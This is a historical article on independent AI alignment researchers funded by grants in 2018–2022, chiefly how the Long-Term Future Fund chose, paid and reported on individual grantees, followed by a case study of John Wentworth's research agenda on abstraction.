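# Grant-Funded Independent AI Alignment Researchers, 2018–2022

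## Who the independent researchers were and why they worked alone

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Between 2018 and 2022, a number of people did this research without an employer, living on grants that were often tens of thousands of dollars. The most active funder was the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a grantmaking fund within EA Funds. The researchers published mainly on LessWrong, an open discussion site, and the Alignment Forum, which is run by the same team. The Alignment Forum opened in 2018; anyone can read it, but only approved members can post there directly. The researchers had no supervisor to set their tasks, and their results did not go through journal peer review.

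Most of the money came from effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Many of them thought that advanced AI might cause a global catastrophe and that hardly anyone was working to prevent it. In 2017 the movement's career-advice organisation, 80,000 Hours, estimated that fewer than 100 people worldwide were working on making AI safe, a figure that Gavin Leech (2020) quotes in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*. Donors who believed this thought one more capable person was worth funding, even without a position at an institute.

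An independent researcher here means someone who is self-employed and chooses their own agenda. John Wentworth, who quit a data science job in late 2018 and got his first grant about a year later, wrote the best-known guide to working this way, *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021). He warned newcomers that there was no template and that they would have to work out for themselves what to do, what to prioritize and how to be useful.

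Much of the work was conceptual, involving definitions, arguments and mathematics rather than experiments on trained models. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who also made private grants, listed some questions of this kind in a call for applicants, *Funding for alignment research* (Christiano, 2017). One was whether we could find any reasonable approximation to what a human wants if we had unlimited time and perfect knowledge of how that human behaves. Researchers would have to define "wants" before any experiment could answer this.

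People in the field called it preparadigmatic. The term comes from the work of Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science who held that researchers in a mature science share a paradigm, meaning common problems, methods and standards of success. A preparadigmatic field doesn't have these yet. Wentworth's guide quotes Kuhn on optics before Newton, when every writer had to rebuild the subject from its foundations, chose experiments freely, and wrote as much to answer rival schools as to explain nature. Wentworth thought alignment was in the same state, and that anyone working alone therefore had to put a lot of effort into explaining why they had chosen their problem and tools. Readers would take neither choice for granted, and without that explanation the researcher would get neither useful comments nor pay.

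### Three kinds of self-employed worker

Discussions of "independent researchers" in these years often put together people in quite different positions.

Some had their own agenda and no mentor. According to its *April 2019* grant report, the LTFF paid Nikhil Kunapuli $30,000 for "deconfusion" research, which tries to clarify basic concepts before solving problems. Kunapuli approached this by studying complex biological systems. According to the *August 2019* report, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel got $30,000 to work on self-reference using type theory and category theory. Wentworth got $35,000 in the *May 2021* round.

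Others were formally self-employed but worked under someone more experienced. The main example is SERI MATS, a programme that places trainees with established alignment researchers. One reader recalled that it had about six mentors and 31 fellows in the summer of 2022. Wentworth treated such people as a separate group because they did not have to set their own research direction, though they might count as independent for tax purposes.

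A third kind of grant paid for retraining. Stag Lynn received $23,000 from the LTFF in 2019 to spend a year improving technical skills. In *Reflections on my 5 month AI alignment upskilling grant*, a software engineer with three and a half years in industry describes applying to the fund while halfway through an online machine learning course, with no other experience of the subject.

The subject here is people with their own research agenda and no mentor, as distinct from people on retraining grants. A person could retrain on one grant and start an agenda on the next, but the distinction matters for judging results. A retraining grant may have done exactly what the fund wanted even if it produced no research, whereas a research grant that produced none failed unless someone learned something from it.

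### Why they worked outside institutions

There were few institutions to work in. Stephen McAleese's 2022 survey, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, lists 17 organisations and university groups doing technical safety research. Nine of them were founded in 2021 or 2022, including Anthropic, Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center. Someone looking for a post in 2019 could therefore try OpenAI, DeepMind, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), two university centres at Berkeley and Oxford, and a couple of professors. Even in 2022, by McAleese's estimate, OpenAI and DeepMind had only about 20 safety researchers each, and MIRI had about ten.

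Competition for junior posts was stiff. When AI Safety Support, a group that helped people enter the field, asked them in 2021 what they wished for, they requested job security, experienced collaborators and positions with lower entry requirements. The group replied in *AI Safety Career Bottlenecks Survey Responses Responses* (2021) that internships were usually very competitive and often required a research proposal. Research engineering jobs at the industrial labs had lower formal requirements but were also very competitive, and junior researchers generally did not get job security. One suggestion was to apply to the LTFF "and make your own path", which was a smaller step than it looks if even interns needed a research idea of their own.

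Many in the EA movement distrusted universities, which might seem the obvious alternative. Leech, then a PhD student, summarised the objections as heavy paperwork and incentives that favour frequent publication, short-term projects and conformity. Wentworth was ruder, and complained in particular that academics learn to invent stories about how their research will help the world, and that nobody ever checks them. Wentworth said an LTFF application took about a day to write and received a decision in about a month.

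Leech thought this account was incomplete, because universities had far more senior people and the EA part of the field was short of anyone able to guide and train juniors. One reader replied that senior academics would not necessarily have anything useful to say about how to do safety research, and that most people doing it in universities had advisers without very good ideas about long-term alignment. These views are compatible, since an adviser who knows nothing about alignment can still teach a student how to finish a piece of work and tell a good result from a bad one. Some of the later complaints about independent research concern those skills.

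Some researchers worked alone because of where they lived. Steven Byrnes, who had a full-time job and children, took up alignment as a hobby around March 2019 and began looking for funding about fifteen months later. He explained in a comment on Wentworth's guide that joining an organisation was impossible because it meant moving to a different city.

Another argument for working alone came from the state of the field. Wentworth reasoned that if nobody has the right framing, the field needs people who will propose new ones and who aren't committed to the strategies of existing organisations and senior researchers. On this view, independence helps the research, and a mentor might even do harm by passing on a wrong frame. Wentworth advised bringing in knowledge that others in the field lacked, and the examples in the guide range from systems biology and economics to user interface design.

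The argument depends on how a field without a paradigm acquires one. One commenter on the guide started from the same premise but reached the opposite conclusion, that alignment should become an ordinary research field as fast as possible by solving concrete technical problems whose solutions others can measure. The commenter's reason was that good scientists avoid subjects in which they cannot tell whether they are making progress. Kuhn's optics example does not settle the disagreement, because it describes what lone authors did before Newton but not whether more of them would have produced a paradigm sooner.

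Wentworth wanted to work alone and enthusiastically recommended it, while Byrnes worked alone because of where he lived. A person who would have taken a job if one had existed is poor evidence for or against the idea that independence suits research.

### Who paid

The funders were few:

- The Long-Term Future Fund was the main one. In December 2020 the Long-Term Future Fund had five volunteer managers recommending its grants. A forum thread that collected funders, *What funding sources exist for technical AI safety research*, lists it as probably the most active for independent researchers, and Wentworth called it the best available.
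- The Survival and Flourishing Fund began making grants in 2019, mostly with the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Its money could also reach individuals at second hand: in 2021 the LTFF applied to it for $1–1.5 million.
- The EA Foundation's fund, later the Center on Long-Term Risk Fund, took applications from individuals. Richard Möhn applied to it without success, as he recounts in *I'm leaving AI alignment*.
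- MIRI paid for some independent researchers, and for workshops.
- Private donors gave from their own judgement. Christiano is the clearest case, and funded Möhn for nine months between January 2019 and January 2020.

Christiano's call of August 2017 was an early example of an approach to funding that others would share. Christiano planned to give about $120,000 that year at $10,000 a month, enough for one person to work for twelve months. A first application could be a single paragraph. Christiano alone would decide, and said the process would not be accountable to anyone else. The money would probably go to topics outside the usual machine learning paradigms, or to people with unusual backgrounds. There would be little oversight because, in Christiano's experience as a researcher, detailed supervision and roadmaps often did not help open-ended work.

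Christiano offered to put a dollar value on researchers' work after they finished it, instead of supervising them. A researcher could then sell up to half of the credit for the work at that valuation and live on the proceeds. In the worked example, a six-month contract for $60,000 produces research that Christiano values at $300,000, and the researcher sells 30 per cent of the credit for $90,000 to fund the next six months. A low valuation would leave the researcher with little to sell. In the same document, Christiano warned that many people should not take this kind of funding and would do better in a traditional career, but he added that this was hard to judge from outside and left the choice to them.

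### How many there were

Nobody seems to have counted them. The estimates that exist cover larger groups.

Leech found in July 2020 that 94 people had posted on the Alignment Forum since late 2018, and knew of 37 among them who worked on safety full time. Those 37 include employees of organisations. McAleese came closer to a count of independent researchers in September 2022, by taking everyone who had posted on the Forum in roughly the previous six months and excluding those who worked for an organisation already on the list. That left about 80 people, with a range of 15 to 150, out of some 300 technical researchers, but the 80 also include university students and participants in mentoring programmes. An earlier version of the estimate listed independent researchers separately. McAleese merged them into the larger category after readers pointed out that the separate line counted employed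 people twice. One of those readers said a better count of the independents seemed important and feasible.

The databases also tend to leave out independent researchers. AI Watch, a website that tracks people and organisations in AI safety, covers the main organisations, but its compiler, Issa Rice, noted that the people still missing were "mostly individual researchers". The *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, a catalogue of papers, says it had no easy way to follow people without an affiliation. In December 2022, 80,000 Hours revised its estimate of the field's size to about 400 people, with a range of 200 to 1,000. One of its three methods was to add up the staff AI Watch listed at each organisation, which leaves out anyone who doesn't belong to one.

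Any count of these researchers is therefore a guess, but several dozen with their own agendas in 2022, and fewer in 2019, would fit what McAleese and Leech found. The wider field has grown considerably since then. McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in other work.

### The reported problems

People in and around the group complained of isolation, a lack of mentors, weak feedback and uneven quality control. Most of the evidence is testimony, often from comments on posts, so these claims need checking against particular careers.

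Isolation is the least well documented. Respondents to AI Safety Support asked for "a community of people to work with" and for time with alignment researchers. The only figure comes from *2/3 Aussie and NZ AI Safety folk often or sometimes feel*, which reports a 2024 survey of 37 people in Australia and New Zealand who worked in AI safety or hoped to. Two thirds of them often or sometimes felt lonely. Some had jobs in the field and more than half were still trying to enter it, so the figure does not measure the effect of working independently.

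There is more agreement about mentors. Leech called the shortage of people able to train juniors a bottleneck for the whole field. A commenter on Wentworth's guide, arguing for academia or industry, said that people working alone take longer to do good research because intuition develops slowly without supervision, and suggested finding a supervisor in a neighbouring subject. Respondents to the Australian and New Zealand survey rated the lack of mentorship almost as severe an obstacle as the lack of well-paid local jobs.

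Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment*, which explains the thinking behind a training programme for conceptual researchers, gives the bleakest account of feedback. It says that even established researchers got little from the Alignment Forum, that newcomers got almost none, and that criticism mostly came from asking other researchers, whom newcomers did not know. Wentworth agreed that experienced people ignored most posts they found unpromising, partly because there were too many to read, but thought they would usually answer a direct request. A 50-year-old independent researcher advised newcomers not to tie their self-worth to the site's response.

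Quality is the hardest of the four to assess. A reader who had just given notice at work, and was thinking of trying alignment research on savings, told Wentworth that a lot of AI safety research was already of questionable quality, and asked how to find out quickly whether one was suited to it. The criticism applied to the whole field, including employed researchers. Wentworth did not dispute it, and replied that everybody disagreed about how to judge the work. Wentworth had recently discussed this with Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who assessed applications for the LTFF. The two expected that they would rank the same proposals very differently but mostly agree on which ones deserved any money.

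## How the Long-Term Future Fund chose and paid individuals

In 2018 a committee of five replaced Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, as the LTFF's sole manager. Some donors had publicly raised concerns about the fund's management that July. The committee members were Matt Wage, Helen Toner, Matt Fallshaw, Alex Zhu and Oliver Habryka. All had other work, and the fund did not pay them. Beckstead stayed on as an adviser.

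A commenter on the Long-Term Future Fund's April 2019 forum post tried to measure the effect of the change by estimating how many of the new team's 23 recommended grants both individual donors and foundations like Open Philanthropy would have missed. The commenter counted 20, worth $673,150 of the $923,150 total. The estimate was rough, since the commenter set aside three grants to established organisations and assumed that nobody else would have found the rest. But it does show that most of the money now went to individuals and small projects.

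### From the form to the payment

The new team took applications in rounds. For the April 2019 round, the form was open for about a month. After a donor unexpectedly gave about $715,000, the managers reopened it for two more weeks. Nearly 100 applications came in.

The managers could choose only among the people who applied. Habryka wrote in the Long-Term Future Fund's August 2019 report that they would have preferred to fund many other projects over the ones on the list, and that a grant often went to the only available project of a kind they thought important. So an applicant's project did not have to match a manager's idea of the best possible one, though it helped if no other applicant had proposed the same thing.

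Habryka described the voting in reply to a reader's question. The managers put every application into a spreadsheet with a column for each manager and adviser. Each person scored the applications from −5 to +5, mostly without consulting the others, and abstained if they had a conflict of interest. In video calls they then discussed every application that at least one person liked, and agreed who would interview the applicant or call the references. Scores changed a good deal as a result. Nearly every grant that made it through this process had at least two fairly strong supporters.

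Some managers disliked this because it favoured applications that everybody thought vaguely good over ones that somebody was excited about. Halfway through the month they tried another method. Each manager could propose grants for 15 per cent of the budget largely at their own discretion, unless a colleague vetoed them. Managers could also make further proposals for a larger share, which the team added up until the money ran out. The second method produced almost the same list as the first, with one grant added and one dropped, and the team used the second method.

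By December 2020 the fund had settled on using an average score, as its managers explained in a question-and-answer session on the EA Forum. A grant needed an average of 2.5 on the same scale, where zero meant no impact, or a total of 12.5 points from five managers. Two managers who gave the maximum could get a grant approved if the other three averaged a little under 1, but one manager could not do so if the other four gave zero. A strong opponent had more power than a strong supporter, since a single −5 meant that the other four had to average almost 4.4. Jonas Vollmer, who ran EA Funds, thought the system was close to optimal but wondered about lowering the threshold. Another manager thought that pressure to make safer grants had already reduced the fund's expected value substantially.

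The fund's managers could only recommend grants. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the charity that then housed EA Funds, checked that each grant served a charitable purpose and was legally possible, and then paid it. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's official report on the April 2019 round, CEA paid 21 of the 23 grants, a total of $875,150. Of the other two, one did not meet the legal requirements for grants to individuals, and a private donor funded the other before CEA had decided.

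In 2019 the fund had a minimum grant of $10,000 and rejected some people for asking for less. Habryka defended this with a rough estimate that each grant cost CEA about $2,000 to process. Readers objected that the rule encouraged people to ask for more than they needed, and that a $5,000 grant could easily be worth the overhead. The minimum no longer applied by the Long-Term Future Fund's *September 2020* report (2020), which lists several grants of $5,000.

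Grantees had a lot of freedom in how they used the money. Habryka wrote that, apart from legal restrictions, the only condition was that they spend it on the proposed project "in some fashion". Hopes that a fund manager expressed in a write-up were not binding.

### Three ways to convince the managers

An applicant could persuade the managers with a clear application, a reference from someone the managers trusted, or a record of public writing. Because the managers had limited time, these did not carry equal weight.

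After a reader complained, Habryka estimated how long it would take to vet applicants. If the managers knew nothing about an applicant beyond the application form, and the plan required real skill, checking that person took at least five more hours and often ten. Without these checks, Habryka expected the average grant to do more harm than good. For the whole April 2019 round, the extra work would have taken 250 to 500 hours, or perhaps half that if the managers first threw out the weakest applications. Nobody on the committee had that much time, so the first reason Habryka gave for rejecting people was that the plan looked good but the managers had no quick way to assess the applicant.

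The managers would still consider a stranger who sent a good application. Asya Bergal, who joined the committee in 2020, told a physicist that people entering the field did not need a record in AI safety. Bergal looked at whether their earlier work was impressive by the standards of its own field, what their references thought, and whether the proposal made sense and showed that they understood the subject. Bergal then talked to them. Bergal thought it was worth paying a capable person to find out whether they suited the work, because success might lead to a whole career of research. The bar was higher for someone the managers already knew who wanted money for a specific piece of research.

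References mattered more than personal acquaintance. Habryka had never dealt directly with about six of the 14 grantees they wrote up in April 2019, but for most applicants somebody on the team knew somebody who knew them. The clearest example is Joe Collman's $10,000 grant in November 2019 to study AI safety via debate, a proposal to have AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. Habryka wrote in the fund's report on that round that the grant rested mostly on referrals and testimonials. David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, had agreed to guide the project, and Habryka trusted Krueger because of the people Krueger had worked with.

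Public writing gave people without contacts a way to get funded. Habryka counted good judgement in discussions on LessWrong or the EA Forum as evidence about an applicant, and working on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum made it easier to notice. John Wentworth got $30,000 in the same November 2019 round, and one of the main reasons was that several leading researchers had responded well to Wentworth's posts on the Alignment Forum. Any manager could read an applicant's posts, which was an advantage over references, but the applicant had to do a good deal of unpaid work first.

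### Three grants and the doubts about them

The reports published from 2019 to 2021 are unusual because managers often explained what they disliked about a grant they were making. Three of these reports show how much the committee's reasoning could vary.

The fund gave Alex Turner $30,000 in April 2019. Turner was a third-year computer science PhD student who lived on a teaching assistantship and wanted to spend more time on alignment. The project was about impact measures, which are attempts to define mathematically how much an AI system changes its surroundings, so that designers can limit those changes. In Turner's example, a system limited this way and told to make paperclips would make a few thousand and stop, instead of turning everything it could reach into paperclips.

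Habryka liked how Turner worked. Turner had reviewed a long series of mathematics textbooks on LessWrong, asked publicly what to study next, started on original ideas well before finishing the standard reading, and quickly produced something new. But Habryka thought Turner's topic, impact measures, was very unlikely to help with the central problems of alignment, knew other researchers who agreed, and worried that the grant might draw attention away from better approaches. Several alignment researchers whose judgement Habryka trusted were excited about the work, and without their support Habryka would probably not have recommended the grant, or not one of that size. In the write-up, Habryka asked readers to treat the grant as an endorsement of Turner's methods and not of the research direction.

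This was a reasonable way to decide, but it makes the grant weak evidence that the fund's managers could recognise good research themselves. Habryka said the managers did not spend enough time on alignment to put much weight on their own view. The fund gave Turner two more grants of $30,000, one in 2020 and one in 2021.

Collman's second grant, of $25,000 in September 2020, came from a different manager, Adam Gleave, a PhD student in AI safety at Berkeley who had joined the committee that year. Gleave generally thought people did better work inside an organisation, but made an exception because Collman had used the first $10,000 to make progress alone and had begun working with Beth Barnes at OpenAI, who was testing debate with human participants. Collman planned to help with those tests and to build simplified settings for trying out debate algorithms. Gleave hoped the results would help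 Collman convince employers or other funders.

The Long-Term Future Fund's May 2021 report lists a $60,000 grant to Adam Shimi for a year of independent research. Shimi had finished a PhD on the theory of distributed computing in 2020 and had since published on the Alignment Forum. Among these posts, Gleave particularly liked a literature review on goal-directedness, or what it means for a system to pursue a goal. Shimi now wanted to make the concept mathematically precise. Gleave doubted anyone would find a definition everybody accepted, but thought trying would expose assumptions people had not noticed they were making.

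Gleave again had to explain why independent research made sense for Shimi. Shimi already had research experience from the PhD, and Evan Hubinger, then at MIRI, was informally mentoring Shimi for about an hour a week. Shimi also wanted a job at an organisation, but the pandemic had made one hard to find. Gleave's main worry was that other researchers had cited Shimi's earlier work only six times. Gleave did not know that field well enough to judge the papers, and so relied mostly on Shimi's recent posts about AI. Hubinger, a temporary manager in that round, took no part in the vote or the final discussion.

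Other write-ups were much less detailed. In April 2019 Zhu recommended $30,000 each for deconfusion research by Nikhil Kunapuli, Anand Srinivasan and David Girardo. The project descriptions differ, but the reasons for funding them are nearly identical: Zhu found the research promising and learned a lot about AI safety from talking with each of them. Researchers at MIRI would assess the work later. One MIRI researcher had also recommended Girardo. Zhu disclosed having co-founded a software company with Srinivasan. These write-ups give outsiders little evidence for checking Zhu's judgment.

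### The April 2019 controversy

The forum post announcing the April 2019 grants drew more than 180 comments. Much of the anger concerned grants unrelated to independent alignment research. Commenters most often attacked a $28,000 grant to give copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long piece of fan fiction about scientific thinking, to participants in mathematics olympiads. They also attacked a $20,000 grant to someone recovering from burnout. These were the only two grants that CEA did not pay, and private donors funded both.

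Some of the complaints did apply to independent researchers. One commenter was sceptical of a long list of grants, including Kunapuli's, and dismissed another grant as a sinecure for a member of the community. Another was willing to support promising newcomers, as Zhu had, but wanted much firmer evidence from people who had already spent two years in the field. A third wrote that a grant should not depend on living near a manager or otherwise knowing one.

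Habryka answered that complaint by saying that the fund had picked its managers partly because they knew different people, and that only one of them lived in the San Francisco Bay Area. Habryka added that they had come to know many of these people by working with them on actual problems rather than socially, which told them more than an interview could. A critic replied that the fund should not appoint managers who lacked the time to vet strangers, and suggested judging proposals without names attached. Habryka said that people with good judgement in this area nearly always had demanding full-time jobs and that requiring more hours would drive them away, but saw a case for hiring part-time help. Another reader proposed spending about 5 per cent of the fund on a permanent secretariat that would contact applicants, sift out hopeless proposals and send a few lines of feedback.

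Habryka had a reasonable point about who was available, but it does not answer the critic's objection. If the managers are too busy to assess strangers, good applicants they don't know will lose out, however well the managers judge everyone else. Blind review would not have solved this, because Habryka wanted evidence about the person that no proposal could supply, but the secretariat might have helped.

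Critics also asked what standard of evidence the fund used. Habryka thought grantmakers should back whatever they believed was most effective, even when they could not fully explain why, and should put real effort into explaining what they could. The long write-ups were part of that effort, and many readers praised them. Several warned that hostile comments would make future managers less willing to publish their reasons.

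Conflicts of interest became more visible in the following round. In August 2019 Zhu recommended the retraining grant for Stag Lynn, who was then living with Zhu and doing odd jobs for them. Zhu disclosed this, and the report includes a separate assessment by Habryka to compensate for the conflict. Zhu also disclosed having been friends with another grantee, Alexander Siegenfeld, since their student days. After some donors asked about such cases in a 2020 survey, EA Funds began drafting stricter rules for grants to managers' acquaintances.

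In December 2020, Vollmer wrote that some of the April 2019 grants had not been good and that some of the complaints had been correct. Vollmer declined to name the grants, to avoid harming the recipients. Vollmer also said that donors had imagined some of the 2019 conflicts of interest and that the fund had handled others properly, but recalled one that the fund might have handled badly.

In 2019 a reader asked how the fund would find out whether its grants had worked. Habryka answered that the managers had no time for general follow-up and would look closely at a grantee's record when that person applied again. CEA required every grantee to report how they had spent the money, and the managers looked back informally at some controversial or striking cases, but they did a detailed review only when someone reapplied. Someone who failed and left the field might never be reviewed in detail,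 so the managers were likely to learn more about successful grants than failed ones. An outside evaluator later tried to fill part of that gap.

### What a grant left to the grantee

The fund did not set a standard salary, and applicants decided how much to request. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel's $30,000 was meant to support about a year and a half of research, or less than $1,700 a month before tax. Shimi's $60,000 for a year was $5,000 a month. By comparison, Paul Christiano had offered $10,000 a month in 2017.

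Grantees had to use the grant to pay for things an employer usually handles. During the question-and-answer session in December 2020, one commenter compared being self-employed in the United States with joining an institute. Self-employment tax there comes to about the same as the payroll taxes that an employee and employer pay between them, and self-employed people can claim a deduction on business income that employees cannot. They can also buy their own health insurance. By this commenter's calculation, staying self-employed was cheaper even before counting the institute's fee. The commenter warned that the answer might change with income or country, and added that anyone who hated paperwork might sensibly ask for a bit more money and join an institute anyway.

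The institutes were fiscal hosts, which receive a grant on a researcher's behalf and handle the administration while the researcher works independently. The Ronin Institute handled grants from American funders, and IGDORE, a virtual research institute, could accept some European grants. Theiss was another American host. These hosts usually charged less than a university, and some could formally employ the researcher, which helps with health cover or welfare benefits in some countries.

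CEA had already arranged to make tax-deductible grants to individuals, so LTFF grantees did not need a host to get paid. A host was more useful for getting money from other funders, because government agencies generally want to deal with an institution that knows their paperwork, and many charities find it much easier to pay another charity than a private person. The board member warned that even with a host, it might be hard to win academic funding without a PhD or publications. Many of the people the LTFF was willing to back therefore had few other sources of funding when their grant ran out.

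The fund did not promise to renew grants. A manager explained in the same session that it was happy to renew if the grantee had made strong progress and working independently still seemed the best option. But the bar was higher the second time, so getting a first grant was little indication of whether a grantee would get another. The bar rose because of hits-based giving, which means funding many projects that will probably fail in the expectation that a few large successes will justify the total spending. A funder who works this way can take a chance on an unproven person once, but has no reason to continue if the project is clearly not working.

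The fund also had no system for helping people find their next source of income. It sometimes passed applications to other funders, with permission. One manager had considered borrowing the "demo days" at which start-ups present themselves to investors, but doubted that there were enough funders. Another admitted to being pretty worried about the problem and having no great solution. The managers also disagreed about whether people should work independently for long. The fund itself was short of money. It had about $315,000 in hand that December, when its managers thought it could usefully spend around $2 million over the next twelve months.

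### Growth, delays and fewer reports

Bergal became chair in February 2021 and replaced the three funding rounds a year with rolling applications. The idea seems to have come from Ozzie Gooen, a former grantee who also served as a temporary manager. *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (Bergal, 2023) gives the totals before and after the change.

| | 2020 | March 2022 to March 2023 |
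|---|---|---|
| Applications | 211 | 878 |
| Grants | 34 | 263 |
| Acceptance rate | 16% | 30% |
| Total paid | about $1.3 million | about $9.1 million |
| Mean grant | about $38,000 | about $35,000 |

These figures cover all the fund's causes, including pandemics and forecasting, and grants to organisations as well as individuals, so they are not the odds for an alignment researcher. The 2020 rate probably understates a serious alignment researcher's chances, because many applications, such as a request to support a local recycling charity, had no real connection to the fund's purpose. It is unclear why the rate nearly doubled. The fund may have lowered its bar or attracted better applicants, and Bergal saw no particular reason to think that the quality of the grants had declined. The fund grew by making many more grants of about the same size.

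The committee did not grow to match. Managers generally worked three to ten hours a week, perhaps less by 2023, and EA Funds as a whole had one full-time employee, Caleb Parikh. Several managers left to concentrate on their main jobs. Under the old system, managers could plan for a few busy weeks in each round, but now every application had its own deadline. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, which eliminated a major source of money for the same causes. More people applied to the LTFF, each decision mattered more, and at least one manager was busy dealing with the aftermath.

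Between January 2022 and April 2023, the median applicant waited 29 days for an answer, close to the month that Wentworth had told newcomers to expect. Some waited far longer. The mean over the fund's whole history was 54 days, though Bergal noted that a few extreme cases could shift it a lot. Long delays are hard on someone who has left a job or whose previous grant is about to end. Bergal accepted a fair share of the blame, apologised to applicants, and changed the application form to tell people with urgent requests to apply elsewhere as well.

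Under the 2019 spreadsheet system, whatever its faults, five people had argued about each serious candidate. By 2023, a single manager assessed most applications and Bergal gave a second opinion. Bergal said that a "lively epistemic forum" had turned into a "solitary grantmaking machine".

The detailed public reports also stopped. Bergal ended the requirement to write them after the report covering grants up to the end of 2021, because the managers were overwhelmed, and the fund published a database of grants instead. Bergal had hoped that individual managers would keep writing up their reasons voluntarily, but with one notable exception they did not. The fund did release a new report shortly before Bergal's post. Grantees could now also ask the fund not to list them, and 11 per cent of the money it recommended between January 2022 and April 2023 went to grants that it never made public.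 Bergal thought the reduced transparency was worthwhile because it left more time for making grants and attracted applicants who would otherwise have stayed away. But outsiders could no longer see why the fund had chosen most of its grantees, at a time when it was funding more of them than ever.

Rebecca Kagan, who had recently left the committee, criticized the fund more sharply in a comment on Bergal's post. She wrote that the managers had a fair amount of power but little time or training, so they relied on their own networks and on other people's impressions of applicants, which made applicants they had heard of much more likely to get money. In her view, the fund easily supported people from effective altruism and the circle around LessWrong but tended to miss promising candidates from elsewhere. Kagan had left for other reasons, but she decided not to return partly because she doubted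 a system that moved money mainly within existing social circles and with little supervision.

Kagan gave no figures, and a higher success rate among known applicants could partly reflect better applications. But the account agrees closely with what Habryka had told critics four years earlier, when the fund was much smaller. Both managers attributed the practice to a shortage of time, although one was defending it and the other attacking it.

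They differed over the remedy. Kagan wanted the fund to hire people with more time and less expertise, and to train them. Bergal had tried working with managers who seemed weaker and found that this made the bottleneck worse, because the managers sometimes wanted to reject an excellent applicant or missed a serious drawback, and Bergal ended up reading the whole application anyway. Parikh had also become less keen on hiring people close to the hiring bar, but more interested in creating junior posts with proper management. Joel Becker, another commenter, suggested letting junior staff approve grants that carried little risk of harm and sending only the riskier ones to a senior colleague.

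In August 2023 Bergal announced that they were stepping down as chair. They planned to spend their remaining time recruiting managers and to leave any larger reform to a successor, who might appoint a full-time chair, return to fixed rounds, or split the budget among individuals who would each make grants independently. Bergal also thought other funders might gradually replace the fund as the place where anyone could apply for anything at any time, and would have welcomed that change.

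## John Wentworth: a research agenda built on successive grants

John Wentworth has worked on one research agenda since 2019, funded by grants, and has published his aims, forecasts and mistakes. His is therefore the best-documented case of grant-funded independent research working roughly as its defenders hoped. The published record also makes it possible to ask how much of the result came from working independently.

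### The grants

Before he quit his data science job in late 2018, Wentworth had written a fair amount on LessWrong and looked into some problems about agency, meaning what it takes for a bacterium, a person or a program to act towards goals. After quitting, he spent about a year trying different things. He never went to graduate school, though he says in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* that his undergraduate courses looked a lot like a PhD programme. In 2019 he attended the MIRI Summer Fellows Program, a course for prospective alignment researchers, and proposed research directions that excited people at MIRI. Habryka (2019) mentioned this when explaining the first grant, along with strong testimonials from several alignment researchers and the response to Wentworth's posts.

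The public record shows these grants to Wentworth and the people who worked with him:

| When | Recipient | Amount | Payer | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | Wentworth | $30,000 | LTFF | A theory of abstraction |
| Early 2021 | Wentworth | $35,000 | LTFF | Tools to test the natural abstraction hypothesis |
| Late 2021 | Wentworth | $50,000 | Private funder | Six months of general research |
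| Late 2021 | Aysajan Eziz | $45,000 | LTFF | Nine-month apprenticeship with Wentworth |
| 2025 | Wentworth | $258,000 | Jaan Tallinn | General support |
| 2025 | David Lorell | $230,000 | Jaan Tallinn | General support |

Wentworth's two grants in 2021 total $85,000, close to the roughly $90,000 he expected to make that year. The list is probably incomplete, because he applied to the LTFF again in 2023, and he and Lorell, his main collaborator, thank the fund in a 2025 paper.

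In 2021, four of the six managers of the Long-Term Future Fund gave Wentworth's application the highest possible score, one gave a lower score, and one did not score it. Evan Hubinger, who explained the decision in the fund's May 2021 report, found the project very exciting but would have supported Wentworth even if he had not. Hubinger thought that researchers who had shown they could do good work should have "a sort of tenure", so that they could follow ideas other people doubted. He also reported that Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski of MIRI were very positive about the work. Hubinger worked at MIRI too, so much of the evidence behind these grants came from a single institute.

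The $50,000 later that year was for whatever research Wentworth wanted to do. According to *December 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021), the managers passed the application to a private funder because such open-ended work might go beyond what a charity could pay for. Habryka knew little about Eziz, the apprentice, but thought getting more people to work with Wentworth was a good bet.

In October 2023, Habryka was assessing another application for the fund and felt unable to finish without understanding Wentworth's current agenda at least in broad terms. This led to a public conversation on LessWrong, which Wentworth, Habryka and Lorell (2023) published as *Trying to understand John Wentworth's research agenda*.

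By 2025 the sums were much larger. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists separate grants to Wentworth and Lorell totaling $488,000. Twelve evaluators estimated how useful extra money would be to each applicant, and Tallinn decided how much to rely on each evaluator. Both grants go through Lightcone Infrastructure, the charity that runs LessWrong, so Wentworth now has something like a fiscal host, which early LTFF grantees did not need.

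### Why he began with abstraction

Wentworth explained his reasoning in *The Plan* (2021). He thought researchers were too confused about alignment to make progress by trial and error, because they could not tell when a change brought them closer to the goal. He wrote that someone can keep improving a glider's range without getting any nearer to the moon. His examples of unanswered questions included whether an *E. coli* bacterium has a model of the world, whether a trained neural network contains smaller agents with their own goals, and what sort of thing human values are.

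Many of these questions seemed to depend on abstraction, describing a complicated system by a few high-level facts and ignoring the rest. Checking whether a network has a concept of a tree, for example, requires some way to recognise that concept among millions of numbers. Wentworth wanted a "thermometer of abstraction", a tool that would measure such concepts reliably.

The natural abstraction hypothesis, which would make such a tool possible if true, is that many human concepts reflect the structure of the world, so very different minds would tend to arrive at similar ones. Wentworth's favourite example is a gas in a box. Each collision between molecules magnifies any uncertainty about how they are moving, so an observer's detailed knowledge soon becomes useless. Only the total energy (or the temperature), the number of molecules and the volume still help with prediction. This is true for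 a human, an alien or a superintelligent machine, because it follows from the physics of the gas.

If human values were natural in this sense, an AI might form a concept of them without anyone teaching it. Wentworth had argued in the earlier essay *Alignment By Default* that this had a real chance of happening. By the time of *The Plan* (2023), he hoped to search an AI's internal concepts for a suitable target and then redirect the AI's own problem-solving towards it. He called this step "retargeting the search". It requires much better interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks.

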